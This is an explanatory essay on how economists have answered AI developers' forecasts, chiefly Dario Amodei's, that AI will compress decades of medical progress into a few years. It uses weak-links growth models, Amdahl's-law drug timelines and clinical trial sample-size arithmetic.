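# How economists have answered AI developers' claims that decades of science can be done in a few years

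## What the developers claimed

Since 2024 the heads of several leading AI companies have predicted that advanced AI will make science, especially medicine, advance many times faster. The best-known prediction comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, who expects 50 to 100 years of biological and medical progress to fit into 5 to 10 years. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have made similar but less specific predictions. Economists have answered that research is only one step in turning an idea into longer lives. Drugs also have to pass human trials, regulators have to judge the results, and hospitals, firms and households have to adopt what is developed. Better research may not speed up those steps by much.

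Part of the dispute is over what the developers promised. Amodei gave a starting point for the speedup, a multiple by which research would accelerate, and a list of diseases. Altman mostly did not give such specifics, so his predictions are harder to refute but also less informative.

### The argument of *Machines of Loving Grace*

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei described what the world might look like if everything goes right with AI. He covered five areas, from physical health to work and meaning, and was more confident about biology, where he had worked as a researcher, than about economic growth or politics. He warned that the whole essay consists of guesses, but they are unusually specific, and readers can check steps in the argument behind them.

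Amodei's 5 to 10 years start with the arrival of what he calls powerful AI, which he summarizes as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". This AI would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It could do anything on a computer that a remote worker can, carry out tasks lasting days or weeks on its own, and operate laboratory equipment despite having no body. It would also run in millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

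Amodei thought this could happen as early as 2026, or much later. If it happens in 2026, the predicted period ends between 2031 and 2036, which fits his remark that the results might be in place 7 to 12 years after the essay. Nobody can call the prediction wrong yet, and doing so may still be hard in 2036, because the definition combines several abilities that need not arrive at the same time. A system that proves new theorems might still be poor at running a laboratory for a week. Amodei named no test for when the period begins, so a defender of the prediction could always say that it began later.

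Amodei describes powerful AI as a virtual biologist that designs experiments, tells people or robots to run them, as the head of a laboratory directs graduate students, and invents new methods of measurement. Many biologists doubt that AI can do much for them, because it analyses data and good data are scarce in biology. Amodei thinks they are wrong to see AI only as a tool for analysing data.

Inventing methods matters so much to him because he believes that major new tools and techniques together arguably drive more than half of progress in biology. He estimates that perhaps one is discovered each year. His examples include the gene-editing technique CRISPR, genome sequencing, several kinds of microscopy, mRNA vaccines, and CAR-T therapy, in which doctors reprogram a patient's immune cells outside the body to attack a cancer. He gives no source for either figure, and the count depends on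 which discoveries are considered major.

Amodei argues that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as fast. First, a tiny number of researchers make most of them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Second, the discoveries tend to come late. For example, biologists had known since the 1980s that bacteria use CRISPR in their immune systems, but took another 25 years to realise that it could be used for general gene editing. Third, the successful projects were often scrappy ones that few people had believed in, which suggests that ingenuity mattered more than money. Amodei adds that many of the discoveries, perhaps most, do not depend on one another, so a large enough workforce could pursue them in parallel.

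These reasons all come from successful discoveries. The list leaves out brilliant people who spent years on a problem and got nowhere for lack of data, so it probably makes brilliance look more decisive than it is. The 25-year CRISPR delay may also have been partly a wait for cheap sequencing and other tools to mature, and more intelligence would not have removed all of that wait.

Ten times the rate for 5 to 10 years gives 50 to 100 years of progress, which is where the headline number comes from. Amodei calls this the "compressed 21st century". The multiplication needs one more premise, however. Suppose that major discoveries account for a share *s* of progress and speed up tenfold, while everything else goes on as before. Progress as a whole then speeds up by a factor of

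10*s* + (1 − *s*).

If *s* is one half, the factor is 5.5, and 5 to 10 years yield roughly 28 to 55 years of progress. The full tenfold speedup requires the rest of biology and medicine to speed up too. Amodei says that everything else "mostly follows" from the major discoveries, and he expects AI to take on nearly everything that biologists do. But he is assuming a lot, because "everything else" includes turning a tool into a treatment and then testing the treatment on people.

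Amodei is very sceptical that anyone could get 100 years of progress in a single year. Some experiments build on the results of earlier ones, animals develop at their own pace, and laboratories take time to build. If a project needs *n* rounds of experiment in sequence and each round takes a time *t*, the project takes at least *n* × *t*, however clever the people running it. Ten rounds of animal experiments at four months each take more than three years. Extra intelligence can still allow many projects to run at once. This is why Amodei can doubt that a century of progress will fit into a year and yet be open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, an idea he admits may sound absurd. He concedes a fixed delay but sets no firm ceiling on how much progress might follow it.

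The delay belongs to a longer list of things that hold back even a very intelligent system:

- The outside world moves at its own speed. Cells grow, chemicals react and people answer messages no faster because a machine is waiting.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that an enormous increase in computing power lets people predict them only slightly further ahead.
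- People impose constraints, through laws on clinical trials, through habit and through the behaviour of governments. Amodei thinks that regulation or misplaced fear greatly reduced the impact of nuclear power and supersonic flight, although both worked technically.
- Physical laws set absolute limits.

Amodei expects AI to find ways around many of these obstacles over time. For example, it might develop cell cultures that replace some animal experiments, help improve the clinical trial system, or help create new jurisdictions where trials face less bureaucracy. He calls the speed and order of these changes the key question, and economists disagree with him about it.

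Amodei is less worried about delivery, because he regards medicine as a special case. He credits the journalist Matthew Yglesias with the point that drugs take too long to develop, but once they exist people generally get them and use them. Later in the essay he explains that individuals choose most health and consumer technologies for themselves, while the technologies that really stall, such as nuclear power, tend to depend on collective political decisions. The argument is weaker for poor countries, so his estimates for them are lower. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits from AI could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years, and says that this would take a huge effort.

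Amodei expects AI to bring reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, prevention of Alzheimer's, and cures for most genetic and mental illness. He thinks that both new cases of cancer and deaths from it could fall by 95% or more. He notes that cancer death rates have dropped by about 2% a year for decades, which he says puts humanity on track to eliminate most cancer this century anyway. That trend supports "most" but not 95%, since a fall of 2% a year leaves about 13% of the original death rate after a century and takes almost 150 years to bring it down to 5%. His cancer forecast would therefore require AI to do more than compress a century of progress at the current rate.

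Amodei's boldest claim is a doubling of the human lifespan, to about 150 years. He concedes in a footnote that people may not know within his timeframe of 5 to 10 years whether it has happened.

### The economists already in the essay

Amodei borrowed his framework from economics, where the marginal return to labour, land or capital is the extra output from adding a little more of that input while the others stay the same. In his example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. He proposed asking how much more progress additional intelligence would bring if nothing else changed. If it would bring little, some other input has become the bottleneck. The closest existing research he knew of concerns general purpose technologies, such as electricity, and the intangible investments that go with them, such as new skills and reorganised firms.

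Amodei also wrote that some people might have the opposite worry, that real-world data or social factors limit progress so tightly that better-than-human intelligence would add very little. In a footnote, he credited Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, and Yglesias with raising this as a serious concern. He doubted that they fully believe it but said the view is not crazy.

In the acknowledgements, Amodei thanked another economist, Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford University, for reviewing a draft. The essay attributes only one argument to Brynjolfsson, and it is more optimistic than Amodei's own view. Amodei doubted that AI could run a planned economy, and Brynjolfsson replied that firms such as Walmart and Uber are starting to know enough to understand consumers better than any decentralised process could. Amodei remained cautious about growth. He described growth of 20%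 a year in developing countries as a "dream scenario" and said explicitly that it would not happen by default.

Amodei listed the bottlenecks himself, so an economist who disagrees with him has to show that they limit progress more, or for longer, than he supposes.

### Altman and Hassabis

Altman published *The Intelligence Age* in September 2024, a few weeks before Amodei's essay. He wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might arrive "in a few thousand days", though it could take longer. This timeline is imprecise, since 2,000 days is five and a half years and 5,000 is almost 14 (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*).

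Altman was even vaguer about science, and gave no dates. The Chinese website Cyzone reposted his full English text in *Sam Altman最新雄文*. "At some point further down the road", he wrote, AI systems will help to build better successors and "make scientific progress across the board". Fixing the climate, founding a space colony and discovering all of physics "will eventually become commonplace", although this "will happen incrementally". He wrote that getting there needs "compute, energy, and human will".

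Altman (2025) was more guarded in *Three Observations*, posted in February of that year. He wrote that "scientific progress will likely be much faster than it is today", that this effect may surpass every other effect of AI, and that "we can now imagine" curing all diseases. He expected the impact to be uneven, with some industries changing very little, and wrote that the world "will not change all at once; it never does". Economists who study diffusion, the spread of a new technology through firms, institutions and households, would agree with that last point.

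The observations in the title concern the economics of AI. Altman wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources spent on training and running it, so each equal gain in intelligence requires multiplying those resources by the same factor. But he also wrote that the social and economic value of a steady rise in intelligence is "super-exponential". If intelligence *I* equals the log of resources *R*, and value grew as *e*^*I*, then value would rise in proportion to *R*. Altman claimed that value rises faster than that, so he saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

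Altman gave no evidence for this step, but he did give price data for his other observation, that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year. The step is also hard to reconcile with the view of Amodei, who expects decreasing marginal returns to intelligence, even when AI builds better AI, because other inputs run short. On this point, Altman is further from Amodei than most economists who worry about bottlenecks are.

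Altman gave a figure like Amodei's only in June 2025. He wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that if people can do "a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month", the rate of progress "will obviously be quite different". The surrounding sentences discuss AI research, better algorithms and new computing hardware, so this was not a forecast about medicine. His one dated prediction about science was that 2026 would likely bring systems that can "figure out novel insights". For 2035, he wrote that "maybe" people would solve high-energy physics one year and begin colonising space the next. He thought that with abundant intelligence and energy, and good governance, humanity could "theoretically have anything else".

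Three months later, in a post called *Abundant Intelligence*, Altman wrote that with 10 gigawatts of computing power AI could "maybe" work out how to cure cancer. He did not say how long it would take to test a cure.

Apart from the prediction about novel insights in 2026, little of what Altman says about science can be tested. He calls AGI, or artificial general intelligence, "a weakly defined term", so predictions can't be timed from its arrival. In these texts he doesn't say how many times faster science as a whole would become, set a target for any disease, or discuss clinical trials.

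Hassabis, who shared a Nobel Prize for using AI to predict protein structures, said in April 2025 that the end of disease could be within reach in the next decade, according to CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*. In the same interview, he said that designing one drug takes an average of ten years and billions of dollars, and that AI might cut that time to months or even weeks.

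### How a drug gets from idea to patient

Ten years is roughly what the whole journey to the patient takes, and design is only the beginning of it.

Drug discovery usually starts with a target, often a protein involved in a disease. Chemists and biologists look for a molecule that acts on the target, then alter it until it is strong enough, reaches the right tissue and does no obvious harm. In the preclinical stage that follows, researchers test the molecule on cells and animals. If the results look good, the company asks a regulator, such as the Food and Drug Administration in the United States, for permission to try the drug on people.

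Human testing normally has three stages. In Phase I, a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, take the drug so that researchers can check its safety and find a tolerable dose. Phase II involves up to several hundred patients and gives the first indication of whether the drug works. In Phase III, researchers usually assign hundreds or thousands of patients at random to the drug or a comparison, then wait for the endpoint, the outcome that the trial measures, such as death or a fracture. The company then submits its evidence to the regulator, which commonly takes six months to a year to review it. After approval, doctors still have to prescribe the drug, and somebody has to pay for it. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter Phase I fail before approval.

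Hassabis's faster timetable applies to the start of this path. In Bloomberg's *DeepMind CEO Sees AI Cutting Drug Discovery From Years to Months* (2025), he said he would like to see discovery take months instead of years within "the next couple of years". If discovery and preclinical work take four of the ten years and AI cuts them to three months, that would be a large gain, but the drug would still take six years and three months to reach patients. Isomorphic Labs, the Google spinoff where Hassabis works on drug discovery, still had its cancer drugs in preclinical testing in early 2026 and hoped to start clinical trials by the end of the year, according to Fortune (2026).

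Amodei's tenfold acceleration also applies to the start of the path, or even before it, since a tool like CRISPR has to exist before anyone can design a treatment around it. For diseases to disappear within his 5 to 10 years, the later stages have to get shorter too. He argues that they will, because drugs that work very well get through trials faster.

### Who answered whom

Much of what economists have written on the subject takes on the general idea that AI will speed up science and growth, and they have seldom addressed Altman's essays by name. The direct exchanges include these:

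- Tyler Cowen, economist, on *Machines of Loving Grace*, October 2024. In Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario*, Cowen quoted the passage about marginal returns and wrote that he sees human imperfections and existing institutional and legal constraints as "more binding" than Amodei does. He therefore expects slower progress, though he gave no rate of his own and agreed with much of the essay.
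- Cowen again, with Altman in person, October 2025. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, the two discussed what OpenAI's then-future model GPT-6 might do for scientific research. This was an interview and not a reply to any of the essays.
- James Pethokoukis, a journalist and policy analyst and not an academic economist, on *The Gentle Singularity*, soon after it appeared in June 2025. In Faster, Please!'s *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, he treated the essay as an attempt to persuade as well as to inform. He described its forecast as built on several feedback loops running at once: AI improves research, the research yields better AI and robots, and these build the infrastructure for still more powerful AI.

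## Economic theory: what happens when only intelligence becomes abundant

Amodei asked how much more progress additional intelligence would bring if nothing else changed. The standard answer in growth economics depends on whether intelligence can replace the other things that progress needs. If a computer model could stand in for a clinical trial, abundant intelligence would be enough on its own. If every new drug needs both an idea and a trial, a million extra ideas do little good until someone runs more trials or shorter ones. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Stanford growth economist Charles Jones (2026) uses the term "weak links" for tasks that are all needed for an output, so that the slowest ones limit how fast it can be produced.

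### The weak-links formula

Suppose that AI makes one input to production more productive and leaves everything else as it was. Output is then

*Y* = (*sA*^*r* + 1 − *s*)^(1/*r*), where *r* is below zero.

*Y* is output, set to 1 today. *A* is the productivity of the input that AI accelerates, also set to 1 today, so *A* = 10 means this input does ten times as much. Today this input accounts for a share *s* of total costs, and everything else accounts for 1 − *s*. The exponent *r* describes how easily one input can replace the other. The further *r* is below zero, the harder it is to replace one with the other. Economists more often quote the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − *r*), which is below one whenever *r* is below zero.

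Because *r* is negative, *A*^*r* shrinks towards zero as *A* grows, so output stays below (1 − *s*)^(1/*r*) however large *A* becomes. With *r* = −1, the ceiling is 1/(1 − *s*).

Jones likes to illustrate this with software, which accounts for about 2% of American GDP. If software became infinitely productive, output would rise to 1/0.98, or about 1.02, times its present level. As Jones put it in a May 2026 talk, people would be "just 2% richer with infinite software". The example covers only tasks that software already does and holds everything else fixed, including the discovery of new ideas, so it is a limiting case and not a forecast.

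Jones and Christopher Tonetti, also an economist at Stanford, apply the same formula in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) to work that a person could do at a computer. About two thirds of GDP goes to labour, and they assume half of that pays for cognitive work, so *s* is one third. With σ = 0.3, making all that work infinitely productive would raise GDP by about 19%. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post on the blog Conversable Economist by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, also gives 19%. But it describes the automated part as 50% of all inputs, which would give about 35%.

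These results are sensitive to *r*. The table shows the highest output the economy could reach, as a multiple of today's, if one part of it became infinitely productive.

| Part that becomes infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 (*r* = −2.33) | σ = 0.5 (*r* = −1) | σ = 0.75 (*r* = −0.33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2%) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive work (one third) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95% of the economy | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

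If *r* reaches zero, the ceiling disappears, and infinite productivity at even one task makes output infinite.

Most of the gain also comes early. With *s* at one third and *r* = −1, a tenfold improvement raises output to 1.43, and an infinite one raises it only to 1.5. If the other inputs stayed fixed, it would hardly matter whether Amodei's powerful AI worked at 10 times human speed or at 100.

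### An invented drug programme

Suppose that a drug takes four years to discover and eight years to test and review. The numbers are invented, but they show what the formula means for a single project. The steps follow one another, so their times add up. If AI makes discovery *A* times as fast, the programme takes 4/*A* + 8 years, and dividing the original 12 years by this gives the speed-up:

12 / (4/*A* + 8) = 1 / (*s*/*A* + 1 − *s*), with *s* = 1/3.

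This is the weak-links formula with *r* = −1. Nobody has to estimate *r* here, because its value follows from each step having to wait for the previous one to finish. Computer engineers call the same equation Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it speeds up.

| | Discovery | Trials and review | Total | Speed-up | Full rounds in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
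| Today | 4 years | 8 years | 12 years | 1 | 0 |
| Discovery ten times faster | 0.4 years | 8 years | 8.4 years | 1.4 | 1 |
| Trials and review also cut to one year | 0.4 years | 1 year | 1.4 years | 8.6 | 7 |

Making discovery ten times faster therefore shortens the whole programme by less than a third. Speeding it up nearly tenfold also requires much shorter trials and review.

The table follows one programme, but AI could also let companies run many at once, which would change the number of drugs but not the wait. If researchers began a thousand programmes on the same day, patients would get nothing for 8.4 years, and then hundreds of drugs might arrive together, or fewer if most candidates kept failing. Amodei's prediction relies on running many independent projects in parallel. One round of such projects could bring much progress if researchers could list the promising ideas in advance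 and test them all.

Researchers can't use the results of a round until it ends. If a trial shows that a drug hit its target but the patients got worse anyway, they need a new target, and the next attempt starts in year nine. A century at the old pace has room for eight rounds of 12 years. Ten years have room for seven rounds if trials are short, which is close to Amodei's compressed 21st century, but for only one if discovery alone gets faster. The real difference is smaller, because researchers learn a good deal from animal experiments and early trials before a programme ends.

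The number of programmes that can run in parallel is also limited, because every trial needs patients, hospitals and staff, and a regulator has to read every application. Cowen (2025), in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, imagined AI that produces good drug ideas ten times as fast. Cowen wrote that until the Food and Drug Administration improves, "the relevant constraint is the rate of drug approval". But these limits are easier to lift than a delay. A government can hire more reviewers, but however much money is spent, doctors must still wait five years to see whether a patient survives that long.

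### Cost disease and the O-ring

Cowen's broader argument, about the economy as a whole, starts from the "cost disease" that William Baumol described in the 1960s. Performing a string quartet takes as many players and minutes as it did two centuries ago, but the players' wages have risen with everyone else's, so live music has become expensive compared with manufactured goods. In general, spending shifts towards sectors that improve slowly.

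In the weak-links formula, too, further improvements to the accelerated input matter less as it becomes more productive. With *r* = −1 and *s* at one third, a tenfold improvement cuts that input's share of total costs from 33% to about 5%.

In *Tyler Cowen*, a podcast interview recorded in 2024, Dwarkesh Patel asked Cowen why AI would not bring annual economic growth above 20%. Cowen guessed that government, health care, education and nonprofit organisations make up half of the American economy. He said many of them would use AI badly, and that better users might take 30 years to replace them. Patel objected that the cost disease comes from a shortage of workers, and that AI could give every barbershop a thousand times as many. Cowen replied that the problem is more general. When one factor of production becomes plentiful, he said, the others hold output back more. In 2025 he told *The Economist*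 that these include energy, human stupidity, regulation, data and sluggish institutions, according to Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025).

Patel's objection succeeds against the version with barbers but is weaker against the general version. However, Cowen's list mixes very different kinds of limits. Companies can build power stations and collect data, and how long that takes is an empirical question that cannot be deduced from the principle.

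Cowen also uses the O-ring model, which the economist Michael Kremer published in 1993 and named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In this model, production takes many steps, and a mistake at any one of them can ruin the product. If nine out of ten steps become flawless but the last still fails half the time, half of the products are still worthless. Cowen expects people to become the worst performers wherever they work with AI, so that much of its extra intelligence is wasted. He makes an exception for specialised calculations that AI can do without a human collaborator. That exception is large for science, since it might cover much of mathematics and computer modelling, though not hospital trials.

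Another of Cowen's arguments is weaker. He points out that people with higher IQs earn only modestly more, which suggests that adding intelligence does not raise productivity dramatically. But this evidence comes from differences between people, and powerful AI would lie far outside the human range. Cowen anticipates this objection and relies on the O-ring model to answer it.

### Automating most tasks and automating all of them

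Growth theory does not automatically favour the sceptics. In many standard models, more researchers mean more growth, so millions of AI researchers should raise growth a great deal. Patel made this argument to Cowen using an earlier model of Jones's, in which population is the main input. Cowen answered that the model relies far too much on one factor. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, a response to Amodei from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a Washington think tank, adds another difficulty by pointing out that the economy has already gained a great many researchers. Yet Jones notes that American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, even as electrification, antibiotics and the internet arrived.

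Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, worked out what happens when research itself consists of weak links. (Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones are economists too, and Benjamin Jones is a different person from Charles.) Their results depend on how much of the research AI takes over:

- If AI takes over some research tasks and then stops, the remaining human researchers become the limit. In the authors' main case, the economy ends up richer but its long-run growth rate does not change.
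- If AI takes over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, long-run growth is permanently faster. The same number of researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks.
- If AI takes over every research task, growth can explode. More ideas raise output, which pays for more machines, which produce more ideas.

A simplified equation for the last case is d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1+φ), where *A* now stands for the stock of ideas and φ is above zero. *A* becomes infinite at the finite time 1/(φ*A*₀^φ), where *A*₀ is the stock at the start. No real economy will have infinite income, so factors outside the model must change the path of growth by then.

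The difference between automating most tasks and automating all of them depends on σ being below one. Aghion and colleagues show that if σ equals one, growth can explode with only half the tasks automated, given suitable values for the other parameters.

The economists' result still allows for large gains from automating most tasks. In the table above, infinite productivity in 95% of the economy multiplies output by 3.6 if σ is 0.3 and by 20 if it is 0.5. Spread over 20 years, this would add between 6% and 16% a year to normal growth. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reply to the cost disease argument that the temporary gains could be massive even if regulation or a preference for human work keeps large parts of the economy unautomated. They thought explosive growth this century was about as likely as not if AI automates nearly everything. Their reply shows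 that bottlenecks don't rule out rapid growth. But it requires AI to do nearly all of the economy's work, including the physical work, and Amodei's powerful AI has no body of its own.

### Acemoglu's estimate of 2024

The most widely quoted low estimate of AI's economic effects comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he used a formula that needs only two numbers:

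gain in total factor productivity = share of GDP in the affected tasks × average cost saving on those tasks.

Acemoglu estimated that AI would affect tasks worth 4.6% of GDP within ten years and would cut their cost by about 14.4%. Multiplying the two gives a 0.66% rise in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) over the decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. For small improvements, the weak-links formula gives the same answer whatever the value of *r*, so the estimate depends on the two inputs and not on any view about bottlenecks. The cost-saving figure came from experiments with early chatbots. Jones and Tonetti report that Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and got 0.7 percentage points a year, at least seven times as much.

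Acemoglu left out the possibility that AI would transform science because he did not expect large advances of that kind within ten years. He calculated the gains from doing existing work more cheaply. Since he assumed that science would not speed up much, his estimate is not evidence against Amodei's claim that it will.

### How long it takes to remove the weak links

Jones and Tonetti include science in their model. Either people or machines can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. Research produces ideas that improve machines, which then take over more tasks in both production and research. Output rises and pays for more research. Jones and Tonetti call this loop a flywheel. The tasks that still need people slow it down, because people improve by only 0.5% a year in the model.

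Jones and Tonetti fitted the model to American data from 1950 onwards. No official statistics record which tasks machines have taken over, so they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks and estimate how far firms had automated each one in different years. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in the private business sector in 1950 and 81% in 2023. From these figures they inferred that machines got better at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. In the computer industry, the gap was 9.5 points.

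They then ran the model forward with each of these gaps. The results below are from their draft of 29 March 2026, where they warn that the numbers may change.

| | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Over 6% a year by 2030, almost 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above its previous trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

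In the slower simulation, growth looks the same for 75 years whether machines will eventually do every task or only 97% of them. If the world is like that, economists will not be able to tell from growth statistics which is true until about 2100.

Jones and Tonetti emphasise that growth explodes slowly even in the faster simulation, which is fair, since the process takes decades. But growth of 6% by 2030 would be three times the American average, and few economists would call that business as usual. One assumption, about how much machines improve as ideas accumulate, separates this simulation from the one in which hardly anybody notices a change by 2060. When Jones and Tonetti presented the work in February 2026, Balsinde's (2026) summary, in *Past Automation and Future AI*, described explosive growth with a delay of about 75 years, and infinite income only after some two centuries. By March,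 they had a simulation in which it took less than 40 years.

Jones's slides from May give higher figures again, with growth reaching 13% in the fast case. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor, a blogger who heard Jones speak, dates this to 2040 and argues that 13% is too low. The blogger expects at least 30% by then, because they think automation will happen earlier than Jones is willing to imagine.

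The estimates of past automation are also shaky. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to produce them, which they call a "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, their gap of 3.6 points for private business falls to 0.1. Jones acknowledges such problems, writing that the perspective in his essay "will likely prove to be incorrect on many dimensions" (quoted in Arnold Kling, 2026, *AI links, 8/21/2026*).

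GDP is also an imperfect measure of what Amodei promised. A cheap cure for a common disease could add years to millions of lives without raising GDP much. Conversable Economist, which otherwise predicts modest growth, suggests that better health could matter more for well-being than any effect on output. The simulations are better evidence about economic growth than about medicine, where the drug programme is the closer model.

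Jones expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He disagrees with the developers mostly about whether this takes 5 years or 30.

### Can intelligence remove the other limits?

Amodei accepts much of this for the short run, but he expects AI to find ways around the other limits over time. In terms of the formula, he expects the slow part of the process to shrink.

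Economic theory gives him some support, because removing a bottleneck becomes more valuable as the other steps speed up. In the invented drug programme, cutting a year from the trials at first makes the whole programme 9% faster. After AI has cut discovery to 0.4 years, the same cut makes it 14% faster. Jones likewise notes that weak links earn high returns, which should attract effort and money. But the incentive does not guarantee success. Self-driving cars were a highly profitable goal, yet Jones points out that developing them has taken more than 20 years since the desert race of 2005.

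The economist Dominic Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, made the incentive argument against Jones and Tonetti. In their model, a single stock of ideas improves every task, so nobody can aim research at the bottlenecks. Coey also objected that the model treats ideas about AI like any other ideas and so cannot represent AI that improves itself. It has no digital workers who could add to the slow-growing human workforce. And it takes its main parameters from the past, although AI might change how productive research is, so its prediction of slow growth will not persuade an optimist who believes that AI breaks with history.

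I think of this last objection as the most damaging to any confident forecast, and the faster simulation answers only part of it.

The figures Coey quotes, such as output 4% higher by 2040, match those Jones showed in February, before the March draft added the computer-industry case. That case allows for a break with the past, but it still has one stock of ideas and no digital workers. Coey quotes the economists' saying that it takes a model to beat a model, and concedes that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them.

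*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and research, describes a model by Davidson and colleagues (2026) in which innovation in one field promotes innovation in others. In this model, growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

The elasticity σ therefore matters because it determines how much a fixed bottleneck limits output, and the evidence on it favours the economists. Jones and Tonetti cite estimates of how easily capital replaces labour that range from 0.3 to 0.7, and they argue that the figure for individual tasks must be lower still. They also show that computers' share of income in American business fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% even as computing power grew enormously, as the formula predicts when σ is below one. But these figures describe ordinary production, not biomedical research. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence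 in Research and Development*, proposes measuring the marginal returns to intelligence field by field, from cancer drugs to software design. His approach uses the share of research tasks that AI performs, its productivity at them and the strength of the bottlenecks.

Amodei can accept a low σ, because his prediction depends more on how fast the slow part shrinks. By Jones and Tonetti's measure, machines have taken over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year in private business and 4.2% in the computer industry. At those rates, they would take over 16% and 34% of the tasks in ten years. Cutting the invented programme's trials and review from eight years to one within a decade would require shrinking them by about 19% every year. The comparison is rough, because a task is not the same as a year of waiting, but even the computer industry has removed its human bottlenecks much more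 slowly than that.

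## Clinical trial data: would better drugs make trials shorter?

Amodei argued in 2024 that better drugs could shorten clinical trials, because much of the delay comes from having to evaluate drugs that "barely work or ambiguously work". The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge studies to tell whether it does more good than harm. A drug that works very well is easier to judge. By this argument, trials should get shorter if AI designs such drugs, even if nobody reforms the trials.

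He estimated the delay at about one year from start to finish for a drug. He thought this still allowed for radical change in 5 to 10 years, as long as many drugs go through trials in parallel and each disease needs only a few tries.

The one-year figure came up again in February 2026, in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel. Ruxandra Teslo, a geneticist who campaigns for faster trials, attacked it in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution excerpted. She quotes Amodei as saying that trials will, "let's say", take one year. But in the published transcript, Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei says that trials will go "much faster than we're used to, but not infinitely fast", and Patel then says "suppose it takes a year". The mistake does little to weaken her argument, since Amodei had already written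 the figure himself. However, he wrote it about drugs that work really well, such as the COVID vaccines, and not about trials in general.

### Why a strong drug needs fewer patients

Amodei is right about the arithmetic. Suppose researchers divide patients at random into two groups of *n*, give one group the drug, and compare the groups' average blood pressure afterwards. Patients differ, so the averages would differ a little even if the drug did nothing. Let *d* be the drug's effect in standard deviations, the usual measure of how much patients vary. Chance alone typically separates the averages by about √(2/*n*) standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drug's effect at the usual threshold of significance, researchers need *d* to be about 2.8 times that. Solving for *n* gives

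*n* ≈ 2 × 2.8² / *d*² ≈ 16/*d*² patients per group.

A trial needs about 400 patients per group to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, which is small, but 25 per group to detect an effect of 0.8. So a drug with four times the effect needs a trial one sixteenth the size.

The saving in time is less impressive. A simple trial lasts as long as it takes to recruit everybody, plus the time needed to follow the last patient:

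length = 32/(*d*²*R*) + *F*,

where *R* is the number of patients recruited per month and *F* is the follow-up in months. The strength of the drug appears only in the first term. The table assumes that researchers recruit 40 patients a month.

| | Weak drug (*d* = 0.2, 800 patients) | Strong drug (*d* = 0.8, 50 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Result visible after 3 months | 23 months | 4 months |
| Result visible after 5 years | 80 months | 61 months |

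The strong drug saves 19 months in both rows, which is most of the trial when the result comes quickly but less than a quarter of it when the result comes slowly. A company with a weak drug could save some of this time by paying to recruit at more hospitals, so part of what a strong drug saves is money.

When the endpoint is an event, such as a death or a fracture, however, the number of events matters more than the number of patients. A trial with two equal groups needs about 31/(ln *h*)² events in total, where *h* is the rate of events on the drug divided by the rate without it. If the drug prevents a fifth of the events, researchers have to wait for about 630. If it prevents half, they need only 65. A strong drug can therefore shorten the wait itself, provided it starts working soon after people take it.

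Side effects are a separate problem. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect, researchers can be 95% confident only that it affects fewer than about one person in 1,000. A trial of 50 people can't rule out a side effect that affects one in 20. If a harm takes five years to appear, no shorter trial can find it, however good the drug is. Dying patients may accept that uncertainty, but it is much harder to accept for healthy 50-year-olds who would take a preventive drug for decades.

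### A trial's chance of success and its length

The American trade group BIO reviewed drug programmes from 2011 to 2020 and published these averages, which the industry still uses:

| Stage | Average time | Share of drugs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase II | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase III | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Regulatory review | 1.3 years | 91% |
| All stages | 10.5 years | 8% |

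These times cover more than running a single trial, since companies often run several in one phase and need time to plan the next. Even so, testing and review take longer here than the eight years in the hypothetical drug programme.

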